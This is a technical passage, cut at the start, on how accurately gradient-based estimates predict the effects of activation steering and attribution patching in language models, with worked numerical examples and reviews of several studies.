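| E | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 400% |

Rank correlation, sign agreement and recovery of the top two are all perfect, yet the average relative error is 144%. No single correction factor would help, because A's estimate is ten times too small and E's is five times too large. The estimates are good enough for choosing which push has the largest effect, but too inaccurate for deciding how hard to push. For example, A's estimate implies that raising the logit by 3 would take a push more than three times as strong, when the current push already raises it by 9.

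Even a perfect rank correlation does not rule out anti-steering. If every measured change in the table were lower by 1, D and E would reduce the logit instead of raising it, but the ranking would still be perfect.

Another mistake is to calculate a single correlation across all strengths. Larger pushes usually have both larger estimates and larger effects, so the correlation can be high even if the estimates can't rank the pushes at any one strength. Calculating the correlation separately for each strength avoids this.

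### Attribution patching

Researchers have tested first-order estimates most thoroughly in attribution patching, where the push is the difference between a component's activations on two prompts. One pair is "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". The estimate predicts how much less likely "Spain" becomes on the first prompt if the component takes its value from the second.

The estimate is useful because direct patching needs a separate run for every component. In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind count each neuron at each token position as a separate component, which gives 2.7 billion for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

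Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching for language models in a post subtitled "Activation patching at industrial scale" (2023), although papers from 2016 and 2017 had used similar expansions. He suspected that it would work less well for whole layers or the entire residual stream, because replacing more of the activation is a larger change. This matters for steering, which changes the whole residual stream, because most tests of attribution patching concern single neurons or attention heads.

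Syed, Rager and Conmy showed in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that the estimates, though only weakly correlated with the exact effects, were better at finding the components behind a behaviour than a slower search that used direct patching. Finding components depends on how their effects are ranked, and the ranking can be right even when the estimated sizes are wrong.

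Kramár and colleagues were the first to systematically compare attribution patching with other fast methods, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect, patched them directly in that order, and counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching beat every alternative, including patching in random order and patching components in groups. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated sentences.

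Their measure penalises only some mistakes. If an estimate is too high, the researcher can find the error by running the intervention directly, which takes one forward pass. If it is far too low, the component ranks so low that the researcher may never test it. Both failures that Kramár and colleagues describe are underestimates of this kind.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An attention head uses softmax to set how much weight each earlier position gets. When one position receives nearly all the weight, the gradient of the softmax is close to zero, but a large patch can still move the head to where the gradient is larger.

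When the patch changes only one position's score, x, that position's weight is σ(x) if we measure x relative to the other positions. Suppose the patch lowers x from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. The slope at x = 8 is only 0.0003, so the first-order estimate is −0.003, which is more than 250 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. If the attention weight falls by 0.88 and the output rises by 2 for each unit of weight, the corrected estimate is 2 × (−0.88) = −1.76. The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all heads together. On the prompts about cities, it accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

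The other failure occurs when a component has two effects that nearly cancel, such as a direct effect on the output and an opposite effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the true total is 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

To address this, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked. They then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 24-layer model where the indirect effect runs through a single layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.1. The combined score is 12.2/23, or 0.53, so the component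 moves up the list. But the score has lost its sign and is only about half the true size.

Of the three neurons with the largest misses that GradDrop corrected, one had a direct effect 5.35 times its total effect and another had one 12.2 times its total effect, which supports this explanation. The third had no direct effect, so the two cancelling effects would both have to run through later layers. Cancellation also depends heavily on the pair of prompts, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many pairs.

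AtP*, the method with both corrections, can still miss components. To limit this risk, the researchers patch random groups of the components left off the shortlist. Comparing groups with and without a given component gives an upper bound on the size of any missed effect, at a confidence level such as 99%. The test assumes that the effects of components in a group roughly add up.

These corrections don't transfer directly to steering. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream changes the inputs to every later attention head, so there is no single attention calculation to recompute exactly.

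### Results from 2025 and 2026

*RelP* (2025), by Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, replaces the gradient with a "propagation coefficient" from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method starts with a score at the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions. If a component has a score of 6 and receives 4 from one input and 2 from another, those inputs get scores of 4 and 2. Because the coefficient is generally not a derivative, a finite difference can't confirm it, so it has to be checked against direct patching. Zhang and Wang credit relevance patching with finding more faithful circuits, meaning sets of components that reproduce the model's behaviour better.

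Zhang and Wang also measured how far ordinary attribution patching is from the exact effects in models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors and divided by the range of the true effects. They used three tasks. In the first, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" with the right name. In the second, it has to give a number larger than a number in the prompt, and in the third, it has to give a fact.

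| Model | Names | Larger number | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18% | 44% | – |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 36% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | – | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | – | 61% |

The errors are much larger for facts than for names, and they don't consistently shrink in larger models. The difference between tasks may come partly from the patches, which swapped names in the first task but replaced a token with a random one in the other two. The low figure for Gemma-2-2B may also be unreliable, because its tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers that the task is supposed to patch as single tokens.

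In some cases, the estimated rankings were more accurate than the estimated sizes. Kendall's rank correlation ranged from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, meaning that about 68% and 86% of pairs, respectively, were in the right order. Gemma-2-2B on facts had the best ranking despite a size error of 52%, much as in the constructed table.

On the names task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 attention heads with the largest true effects. The head it missed, which detects repeated tokens, had the 7th largest true effect but only the 27th largest estimate, which was 4.4 times too small.

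Zhang and Wang propose a way to flag such cases without running the patch. Their reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

|δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

A score near 1 means that curvature could change the estimate substantially. The head that attribution patching missed scored 1.32. On Pythia-410M, flagging components that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score can therefore help choose which components to check directly, but it can't replace those checks.

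The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between methods. GIM, a recent method that changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation, is designed to find important connections between components. It estimated the effects of single heads significantly less accurately than attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. Zhang and Wang point out that this doesn't make GIM unsuitable for its intended purpose.

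In a GPT-2 example, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Many errors on the same prompt had the same sign, and a component's error tended to recur on other prompts for the same task. A small sample of direct measurements can therefore improve the remaining estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, they measured a sample of neurons and added the median error to every unmeasured estimate. They used the remaining computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. This lowered the average absolute error by 17–26% compared with using all the computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates.

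The sample has to represent the components whose estimates it is used to correct, so the researchers drew it evenly from neurons with small, medium and large estimates. When they instead used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates to correct the rest, the error increased in eight of nine settings. Likewise, measuring only the most promising steering vectors gives a poor picture of how accurate the estimates are for the others. Reducing the average error didn't necessarily help identify the ten largest effects.

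### Predicted and measured shifts for J-lens vectors

Murphy and Brostow tested first-order predictions against actual steering, using J-lens vectors in 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they steered towards 300 words, one at a time, at a layer about halfway through. They used 16 held-out prompts and steered at every position from the 16th onwards. Each push had a norm equal to the median activation norm at that layer, far larger than the tiny changes for which the approximation is guaranteed to work.

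In 18 of the 19 models, steering made 92–100% of the target words the most probable word. For Qwen3-8B the figure was 52%, but it rose to 98.7% when the researchers steered at a later layer, 73% of the way through the model.

The more informative test is how well the estimate predicts side effects, the changes in words other than the target. A push towards "dog" should raise the logit of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". For a push along v_s, the J-lens vector of word s, scaled to length 1, the predicted change in the logit of another word t is proportional to v_t·v_s/|v_s|, where v_t is the J-lens vector of t. Murphy and Brostow compared these predictions with the measured changes in log-probability for a fixed set of 1,500 words.

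Log-probabilities differ from logits by an amount that depends on the push but is the same for every word. The researchers removed it by subtracting each push's average change. They also subtracted each word's average change over all pushes, because some words rise or fall whatever the target is. Adding back the overall average completes the calculation, which they call double centring. A small constructed example shows what it does:

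| Push towards | Change for "puppy" | Change for "engine" | "Puppy" after centring | "Engine" after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | −1 | −5 | +1 | −1 |
| "car" | −4 | −4 | −1 | +1 |

Both words become less likely under both pushes. The push towards "car" lowers them equally, but "engine" gets a positive value after centring because it falls more on average across the pushes. Centring therefore isolates how particular pushes relate to particular words, and removes information about whether a word became more or less likely overall.

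After centring, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured shifts averaged 0.70 across the 19 models, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. The J-lens therefore predicts much of the order of the side effects, even when the added vector is as long as the activation. The earlier normalisation example, where the estimates were too large but in the right order, suggests how this is possible.

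The correlation doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are accurate, because multiplying every prediction by ten would leave it unchanged. Murphy and Brostow also tested only one strength. They report the correlation as a single average at one depth, so it isn't clear how much it varies between models or layers. Each pair of words has only one predicted and one measured shift, which doesn't show whether the prediction held in each of the 16 prompts.

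Shuffled words are also a weak baseline. Related words such as "dog" and "puppy" tend to have similar unembedding vectors, so the dot products of those vectors might predict many of the side effects without any Jacobian. The difference between the J-lens's correlation of 0.70 and the correlation from dot products alone would show how much of the J-lens's accuracy comes from the layers in between.

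## Where the linear approximation breaks down

The error in a first-order estimate can come from the final softmax, which is nonlinear even when every logit changes in proportion to α. It can also come from nonlinearity in the layers between the point where the steering vector is added and the logits. Predicting a logit difference instead of a probability removes only the softmax error, so it helps to know where the error comes from.

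### A model in which only the softmax is nonlinear

Taimeskhanov and colleagues isolate the softmax by using a simplified transformer with no attention, feed-forward blocks or normalisation. The model stores a freely adjustable vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. The vocabulary is divided into concepts of equal size that share no tokens, such as lower-case letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token may come from another. A token has one probability after any context of its own concept and a lower one after any other context. They assume perfect training, so the softmax reproduces the probabilities in the data.

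The steering vector is a difference of means. Because every step before the softmax is linear, the steered probability of a token z has a simple form:

p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(αM(z)).

M(z) is the average log-probability of z in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. It is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for every other token.

Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which the token's probability changes:

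p_α(z) · (M(z) − M̄),

where M̄ is the average of M over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its current probability. A token gains probability while its M is above this average and loses probability once its M is below it. Steering also raises the average, because it moves probability towards tokens with a high M. The average therefore overtakes every token except those with the highest M of all.

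The earlier three-word example follows the same formula, with M = 2 for "purrs", 1 for "jumps" and 0 for "sleeps". Suppose "purrs" and "jumps" both belong to the target concept.

| α | "purrs" | "jumps" | "sleeps" | Average M | Target concept | Log-odds of target concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.33 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
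| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.58 | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 0.98 | 4.13 |

The probability of "jumps" peaks at α = 1, where the average M rises to 1, the M of "jumps". Tokens outside the target concept can also gain probability at first if their M is above the starting average, but they peak at a lower α than any target token. Target tokens therefore keep gaining probability over a range of α in which the others are already losing it.

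The concept's total probability keeps rising even while the probability of "jumps" falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this total follows an S-curve in α, although the α axis may be stretched unevenly. The concept's log-odds grow at a rate equal to the average M inside the concept minus the average M outside it. In the table, this rate starts at 1.27 and approaches 2 as probability shifts from "jumps" to "purrs".

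The researchers write that, at large α, the probability of a non-target concept returns to its unsteered value if the concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M. Under their formula, however, that probability falls to zero.

### Why the damage is invisible to a gradient

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a lower value means better prediction. For small α in the simplified model, steering raises it by approximately

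½ α² Var(M),

where the variance uses the unsteered token probabilities and is averaged over contexts. In the three-word example, the variance is 0.42, so the loss rises by 0.002 at α = 0.1 and by 0.008 at α = 0.2. At α = 1 the formula gives 0.21, while the exact rise is 0.27.

A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss on its training data, so steering it in either direction makes prediction worse. As with KL divergence, the increase in loss has no term proportional to α, so a first-order estimate of the damage is zero.

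The theorem concerns the average over all the training data. On a single text the slope is usually not zero, and steering towards that text's topic can improve prediction on it.

### Why very strong pushes make the prompt irrelevant

Real transformers also normalise what each block reads, so a block's output stays within fixed limits however large α becomes. The term αv has no such limit, because the residual stream carries it forward without rescaling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the vector before the final normalisation as h + αv + R(α), where R(α) collects everything that the later blocks do in response to the push. Once α is large enough, αv is far longer than the other two terms together, and the final normalisation shrinks them to almost nothing. If the push reaches every position, the logits approach

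W_U norm(v),

the unembedding of the normalised steering vector. For large negative α they approach W_U norm(−v). Neither expression contains the prompt.

Suppose that, without steering, two prompts give the vectors (6, 8) and (8, −6) before the final normalisation, and that v = (0, 1). For simplicity, assume that adding αv doesn't change the later blocks' outputs. At α = 10, rescaling to length 1 gives (0.32, 0.95) for one prompt and (0.89, 0.45) for the other, which are still easy to tell apart. At α = 1,000, the two results are nearly identical, at (0.006, 1.000) and (0.008, 1.000).

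The limit for very strong steering is the logit lens applied to v, which can be calculated with a single matrix multiplication, without running the model on any text. The first-order estimate depends on the Jacobian of all the later layers, so the two can have opposite signs for the same word. If the Jacobian maps v to an increase in the logit of "cat", but v itself points away from the unembedding vector of "cat", a weak push makes "cat" more likely and a very strong one makes it unlikely.

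Normalisation also limits how much steering can worsen the model's predictions. In the simplified model, the cross-entropy keeps rising as α grows, eventually by about 1.58 per unit of α in the three-word example. In a real transformer, the cross-entropy levels off because the predictions stop changing.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these results on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, lying, mathematics and medicine. For each concept, they usually averaged activations over 500 generated texts that expressed it, subtracted the average over 500 that didn't, and added the difference at every position of the prompt.

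Most of the eight tokens plotted, chosen because they were the most likely at α = 200, rose to a peak and fell again, while a few kept rising. Steering at middle or late layers favoured tokens related to the concept, such as "cardiovascular", "clinical" and "patients" for "medical". At early layers the link was weaker. The eight tokens are not a random sample of the vocabulary, which limits what the plots show. The theory also predicts that the tokens with the highest M should end up the most likely. This held at the final layer but generally not at intermediate ones, where the simplified model leaves out some of the computation in the remaining layers.

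The S-curve for the whole concept was less reliable. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and asked another language model whether each one contained the concept. They describe the curves as mostly S-shaped and the prediction as true more often than false. Curves were more erratic for early layers, for Llama 2 and for difficult concepts such as lying.

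Some of the exceptions had identifiable causes. At certain steering strengths, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. In Gemma 3 1B, the score for "evil" rose early and then dipped because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter instruction to the judge removed most of the early rise. A dip in a concept score may therefore reflect an error in the scoring rather than in the linear approximation.

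The prediction about cross-entropy held most consistently. The loss on a million tokens of web text rose on both sides of α = 0 in all the models and levelled off at large steering strengths. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as the researchers steered more strongly towards "evil".

### Straight log-odds and abrupt behaviour

A second account starts from the log-odds of a behaviour instead of the probabilities of single tokens. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2026) treats a language model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona. The paper assumes that an activation is a sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions and that a linear probe can read the belief from it. Under these assumptions, adding α times a concept's direction to the activation changes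 the log-odds of that concept by a fixed amount per unit of α, whatever the text.

Examples in the prompt also change the belief. If the prompt contains N earlier questions with answers that fit the persona, the complete formula is

log-odds = b + aα + cN^k,

where b is the starting belief, a and c are the effects of steering and of examples, and k is a power below 1, so each further example counts for less. The behaviour switches where the log-odds cross zero. Suppose that b = −6, a = 2, c = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples before the persona becomes more likely than not. At α = 1 it needs 16, and at α = 2 only 4.

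Every term in this formula changes smoothly, but the behaviour can seem to change abruptly. With 16 examples, the probability of an answer that fits the persona is 0.12 at α = 0, 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.88 at α = 2. The hand-worked softmax example showed that extrapolating from the gradient of the probability can give a very poor estimate of a rise like this.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" They used five personas, such as narcissism and moral nihilism, with up to 128 examples, and fitted the four constants to averages over many prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. The correlation between the predicted and measured number of examples at the switch was 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and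 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B.

The high correlations are weaker evidence for linear log-odds than they may seem. Log-odds of −6 and −9 both give probabilities near 0, so a formula that puts the boundary between low and high probabilities in the right place will correlate well with the measured values even if its log-odds are wrong. Averaging can also produce a smooth S-curve from a hundred prompts that each jump from 0 to 1 at a different steering strength.

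The formula also holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. On Llama-3.1-8B, the S-curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. Beyond that, answers drifted towards a 50% match with the persona, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had a clear effect at only one or a few layers, and none in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

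The drift to 50% is consistent with the limit that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so if a very strong push makes the model give the same answer to all of them, that answer will fit the persona exactly half the time. General incoherence could also produce 50%, so the match is only suggestive.

### When both accounts are true

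The rise and fall of single tokens and the straight log-odds look like competing claims, but the simplified model contains both. Dividing the steered probability of one token by that of another gives

log [p_α(z) / p_α(z′)] = log [p₀(z) / p₀(z′)] + α(M(z) − M(z′)).

The log-odds between any two fixed tokens are therefore exactly linear in α. In the three-word example, the log-odds of "jumps" against "sleeps" are −1 + α at every strength, even where the probability of "jumps" is falling. That probability falls because the probability of "purrs" is rising, which doesn't affect the log-odds between the other two words.

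When the steering strength α is small enough that the layers after the steering vector is added respond almost linearly, the probability of one answer to a yes-or-no question follows an S-curve. With the same model and vector, the log-odds of a token or concept against the rest of the vocabulary can still bend. If the log-odds between two fixed tokens bend, the softmax can't be the cause, and the user has to look at those later layers.

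### The second-order term

The remainder in Taylor's theorem contains the product vᵀHv. To see where it comes from, let φ(α) = F(h + αv) be the output as a function of strength alone. Its slope is the product of gradient and push, written out entry by entry:

φ′(α) = Σᵢ vᵢ ∂F/∂hᵢ = g·v.

Each ∂F/∂hᵢ changes in turn as the push moves every entry hⱼ, so differentiating again gives a double sum:

φ″(α) = Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢ vⱼ ∂²F/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ = vᵀHv.

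The second-order prediction is then

F(h + αv) ≈ F(h) + α(g·v) + ½α² vᵀHv.

Replacing α with −α flips the sign of the gradient term but leaves the curvature term unchanged, so two runs with opposite pushes can separate the two terms. Suppose a push of +α raises the output by 0.3 and a push of −α lowers it by 0.9. The gradient term is half the difference between these changes, or 0.6, and the curvature term is half their sum, or −0.3. Higher-order terms distort both estimates unless α is small.

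By the same formula, curvature turns a correct push into anti-steering when it opposes the slope and α exceeds 2|g·v| / |vᵀHv|. For the earlier logit that changes by 0.8α − 0.05α², the effect peaks at α = 8 and becomes negative only beyond α = 16. A large curvature reverses the effect at ordinary strengths only if the slope is comparatively small.

### The steering Hessian

Azizi and colleagues calculate the curvature of a loss that measures how well the steering vector v produces a behaviour. They choose a token y that signals the behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and define the loss as the negative log-probability of y as the first generated token, averaged over prompts. The steering Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of this loss with respect to the entries of v.

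By the chain rule, it splits into two sums:

H_steer = α² · average over prompts of [ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∇²fⱼ ].

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits at the steered activation, p is the vector of token probabilities, fⱼ is the logit of token j, and yⱼ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others.

The expression with J is the softmax part. For a direction u, it equals the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes Ju across tokens. If two tokens are equally likely and u raises one logit by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, the variance is 1. If the token whose logit rises already has a probability of 0.99, the variance is about 0.04. Var(M) in the cross-entropy theorem is the same kind of variance, because M(z) is the change in the logit of z per unit of α, up to a constant shared by all tokens.

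The expression with ∇²fⱼ is the later-layer part, which comes from the curvature of the logits. It is zero if the logits respond linearly to the push, as they do in the simplified model. The softmax part is never negative, but the later-layer part can have either sign. Azizi and colleagues state that the softmax part usually dominates, but don't report separate measurements of the two.

A matrix with about 4,000 rows and columns is too expensive to calculate in full. The researchers instead measure how the gradient changes when they move v slightly along a direction u:

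H_steer u ≈ [∇L(v + δu) − ∇L(v − δu)] / 2δ.

The Lanczos method, an iterative procedure, uses 40 such products to approximate the matrix's eigenvectors. These are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. The researchers call the 15 directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value "sharp" and those with the smallest "flat". The calculation takes about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card.

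### What the measurements found

Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on four behaviours: positive sentiment, honest disagreement with misconceptions (the opposite of sycophancy), respectful answers to provocation, and refusal of harmful requests. They tested three layers for each model and behaviour, giving 36 conditions. In each condition, they used 20 contrasting pairs to build the vector, 12 other prompts to estimate the Hessian and 100 more for evaluation.

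The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, ranged from 50 for sentiment in Qwen to 3,727 for sycophancy in Llama. Curvature therefore differs greatly between directions, but the exact ratios mean little because the Lanczos method finds smaller eigenvalues the longer it runs. In one condition, the ratio rose from 766 after 20 iterations to 1,488 after 80. The estimates for high-curvature directions are more stable.

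Only 1–5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector lay in the sharp directions. Fifteen random directions would contain about 0.4% on average, so the overlap is several times larger than chance. The sharp component is also longer than these percentages suggest. If a vector of length 10 has 4% of its squared length in the sharp directions, its sharp component has length 2. Removing that component leaves a vector of length 9.8 that points almost the same way.

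A small component of v can account for much of the curvature along v, depending on how large its eigenvalues are relative to the others. Suppose that v has length 1, that 5% of its squared length lies in directions with eigenvalue 4, and that all other eigenvalues are 0.01. The curvature along v is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.21, and removing the small component reduces it to about 0.01. If the other eigenvalues are 1 instead, the curvature falls only from 1.15 to 0.95.

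Azizi and colleagues report that removing the sharp directions from a steering vector v reduces the curvature along v by up to 12 times, with a median of 4. These figures are ratios of the largest eigenvalue of H_steer to the 16th largest, so they compare the highest curvature any vector could have before removal with the highest any could have afterwards. The actual vectors lie mostly outside the sharp directions, so the reduction in their curvature may be much smaller or larger. Calculating vᵀH_steer v before and after removal would measure it.

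The effect on generated text was clearer. At α = 3, removing the sharp component from a sentiment vector for Mistral raised the sentiment score from 0.67 to 0.97, on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). When the researchers repeated the ten sycophancy conditions with 200 completions each, removal improved honesty in all ten, by 0.011 to 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In a control on Qwen, the sharp directions overlapped with the directions in which activations vary most about as little as random sets do, so the two sets are not simply the same. Removing the high-variance directions from the sentiment vector slightly reduced the target behaviour, but removing the sharp ones did not.

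### Does curvature explain why behaviour reverses?

Azizi and colleagues argue that the later layers turn a small push along a sharp direction into a large change in the logits, and that the form of this change depends more on the input than on the concept. As evidence, they steered with the sharp component alone, rescaled to full length. In each of the 36 conditions, the output moved in the wrong direction on 53–100% of prompts.

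To find outputs that steering moved the wrong way, the test counts prompts where the target token ends up less probable than an opposing token. It doesn't compare these probabilities with the unsteered model's. Suppose steering raises the target's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and lowers the opposing token's from 0.30 to 0.25. Steering has helped, but the prompt still counts as a reversal because the target remains less probable.

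As a baseline, random directions produced wrong-way rates of 60–86% in most conditions. The sharp component's rates were similar for sentiment (60–88%), but for sycophancy in Llama they were 99–100%, which is harder to dismiss.

The missing baseline also makes the results for flat directions harder to interpret. At one Qwen layer, the flat component of the sentiment vector had a wrong-way rate of 0%. Azizi and colleagues take flat directions to be those that the later layers barely amplify. If that is right, steering along them would barely change the output, and the 0% rate might mean only that the unsteered model already preferred the target token on these prompts.

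The theory is also incomplete, because the softmax part of the Hessian can't turn steering that favours the target token into steering that favours its opponent. The target's probability is lower than the opposing token's exactly when its logit is lower. If the logits respond linearly to α, the difference between them is also linear in α, however strongly the softmax curves. A reversal therefore means that either this difference had the wrong slope from the start or the later layers made it nonlinear.

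These two causes affect the first-order estimate differently. A large softmax part means that a direction strongly changes the relative logits of likely tokens, and this is already a first-order effect. If a sharp direction lowers the target's logit by 5 per unit of α and leaves all others unchanged, a push along it reverses the behaviour immediately, as the gradient correctly predicts. The failure then comes from the vector rather than the approximation. To tell whether the vector or the approximation has failed, the user can compare the sign of g·v with the measured change from the unsteered model on each prompt.

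Evidence from the generated text is mixed. For sentiment, removing the sharp component strengthened the intended effect even though it made the vector slightly shorter, which suggests that the component had been interfering. For sycophancy, the original vector made answers less honest than the unsteered model's. The researchers varied the number of directions removed in only one condition. Removing five gave the best score, 0.765, which only matched the unsteered model, and removing 25 lowered the score to 0.698, below the original vector's. For sycophancy, removal may have worked by undoing part of a harmful intervention.

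Reversing the sign of the sycophancy vector should have restored honesty if the vector had merely pointed the wrong way, but −v gave less honest answers than +v in six of ten conditions. The curvature term would explain harm from pushes in both directions, but so would any push strong enough to damage the text in general.

Removing the sharp component may help partly because it weakens the steering. On Llama at α = 3, the original vector produced next-token distributions with a KL divergence of about 19 from the unsteered ones, meaning that token probabilities differed by an average factor of more than a hundred million. Removing the sharp component reduced the divergence by a factor of three to four. A fair comparison would weaken the original vector until its divergence was equally low, then check which vector produced more of the intended behaviour.

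Finally, the Hessian describes the average loss over 12 prompts, and only near the original vector at α = 1. Azizi and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms may dominate at the larger strengths they used for generation. Their explanation also requires the effect of a direction to differ between prompts, which an average can't show. Their results are good evidence that a small component can spoil a steering vector, but they don't establish whether curvature is the reason.

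### Matching symptoms to causes

Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table pairs each likely cause with a check that would support it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Supporting check |
|---|---|---|
| One word becomes more likely, then less, while related words take over | Competition in the softmax | Its log-odds against a fixed rival stay straight |
| Behaviour barely changes, then switches within a narrow range of α | Log-odds that start far from zero | Log-odds plotted against α form a line |
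| The effect levels off while the estimate keeps growing | Normalisation | αv is at least as long as h |
| The output is the same for every prompt | αv dominates the residual stream | The top words match the unembedding of normalised v |
| Prediction of ordinary text gets worse for both +α and −α | Second-order damage | The loss roughly quadruples its rise when a small α doubles |
| The output moves the wrong way even for a tiny push | A vector with the wrong slope for this target | g·v has the wrong sign |
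| The output moves the right way at small α and the wrong way at larger α | Curvature in later layers, if the log-odds between two fixed tokens also reverse | Opposite pushes reveal a curvature term that opposes the slope |
| The estimate is near zero but the measured effect is large | Saturated attention, or a target probability close to 0 or 1 | The gradient grows along the path of the push |
| The first token hardly changes but longer text deteriorates | A small component whose effects build up during generation | Divergence from the unsteered model grows with position |
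| A concept score rises, dips and rises again | Scoring errors or degenerate text | Reading the outputs at the dip |
| The push works on some prompts and reverses on others | A gradient that differs between prompts | The sign of g·v varies across prompts |

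## Why the same direction acts differently in different prompts

The first-order estimate α(g·v) uses the same steering vector v for every prompt, but the gradient g depends on the text, so g·v can be large on one prompt, zero on another and negative on a third. The average effect doesn't show how often g·v is negative. If g·v averages 1 across prompts and follows a bell curve, it is negative on about 2% of prompts when the standard deviation is 0.5 and about 31% when it is 2.

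The effect of steering along v can reverse between prompts even without any curvature along v. Suppose v increases a number x in the activation that measures how favourable an adjective is, and the model's score for a positive review is x after "The film was" and −x after "The film was not". The score is linear in x in both prompts, so a first-order estimate calculated on either prompt is exact for that prompt at every steering strength, although steering along v has a context coherence of zero.

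### Evidence from single prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) say their paper, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, was the first to analyse how much steering varies between individual prompts. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test other models' personas and attitudes. For each dataset, they computed a difference-of-means vector and added it to Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on held-out questions.

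One way to measure a prompt's steerability is to take the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that doesn't, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to these differences. A prompt with a negative slope is called anti-steerable.

Every behaviour had a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost 50% of prompts. Where steering worked well on average, the slopes usually formed a single cluster. Where it worked badly, they often formed two, sometimes with one below zero, so the average described neither group. A poor choice of layer doesn't explain the weak results, because a new search on the worst datasets found the same best layer in almost every case.

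Curvature is also an unlikely explanation for these negative slopes. If the output changes by 0.3α − 0.5α², the squared term contributes equally at α and −α, so the fitted slope is still 0.3. Only odd higher-order terms, such as one in α³, could reverse the slope's sign. A measurement at α = 1 alone would show a change of −0.2 and make the same prompt look anti-steered.

### How answer labels affect the test

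One of the datasets concerns willingness to manipulate people. The manipulative answer is "Yes" when the statement in the question endorses deception and "No" when it promises honesty. A successful vector therefore has to push the model towards "Yes" on some prompts and "No" on others.

Ignoring normalisation, adding a fixed vector to the final activation changes the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" by the same amount in every prompt. If the intended answer is "Yes" in half the prompts and "No" in the other half, this helps one half and harms the other. Steering at an earlier layer can help in both halves only if later layers combine the added vector with the content of the statement, so that the gradient of the logit difference varies between prompts. A vector that only favours one label would move half the prompts away from the intended answer, giving an anti-steered share of 50%.

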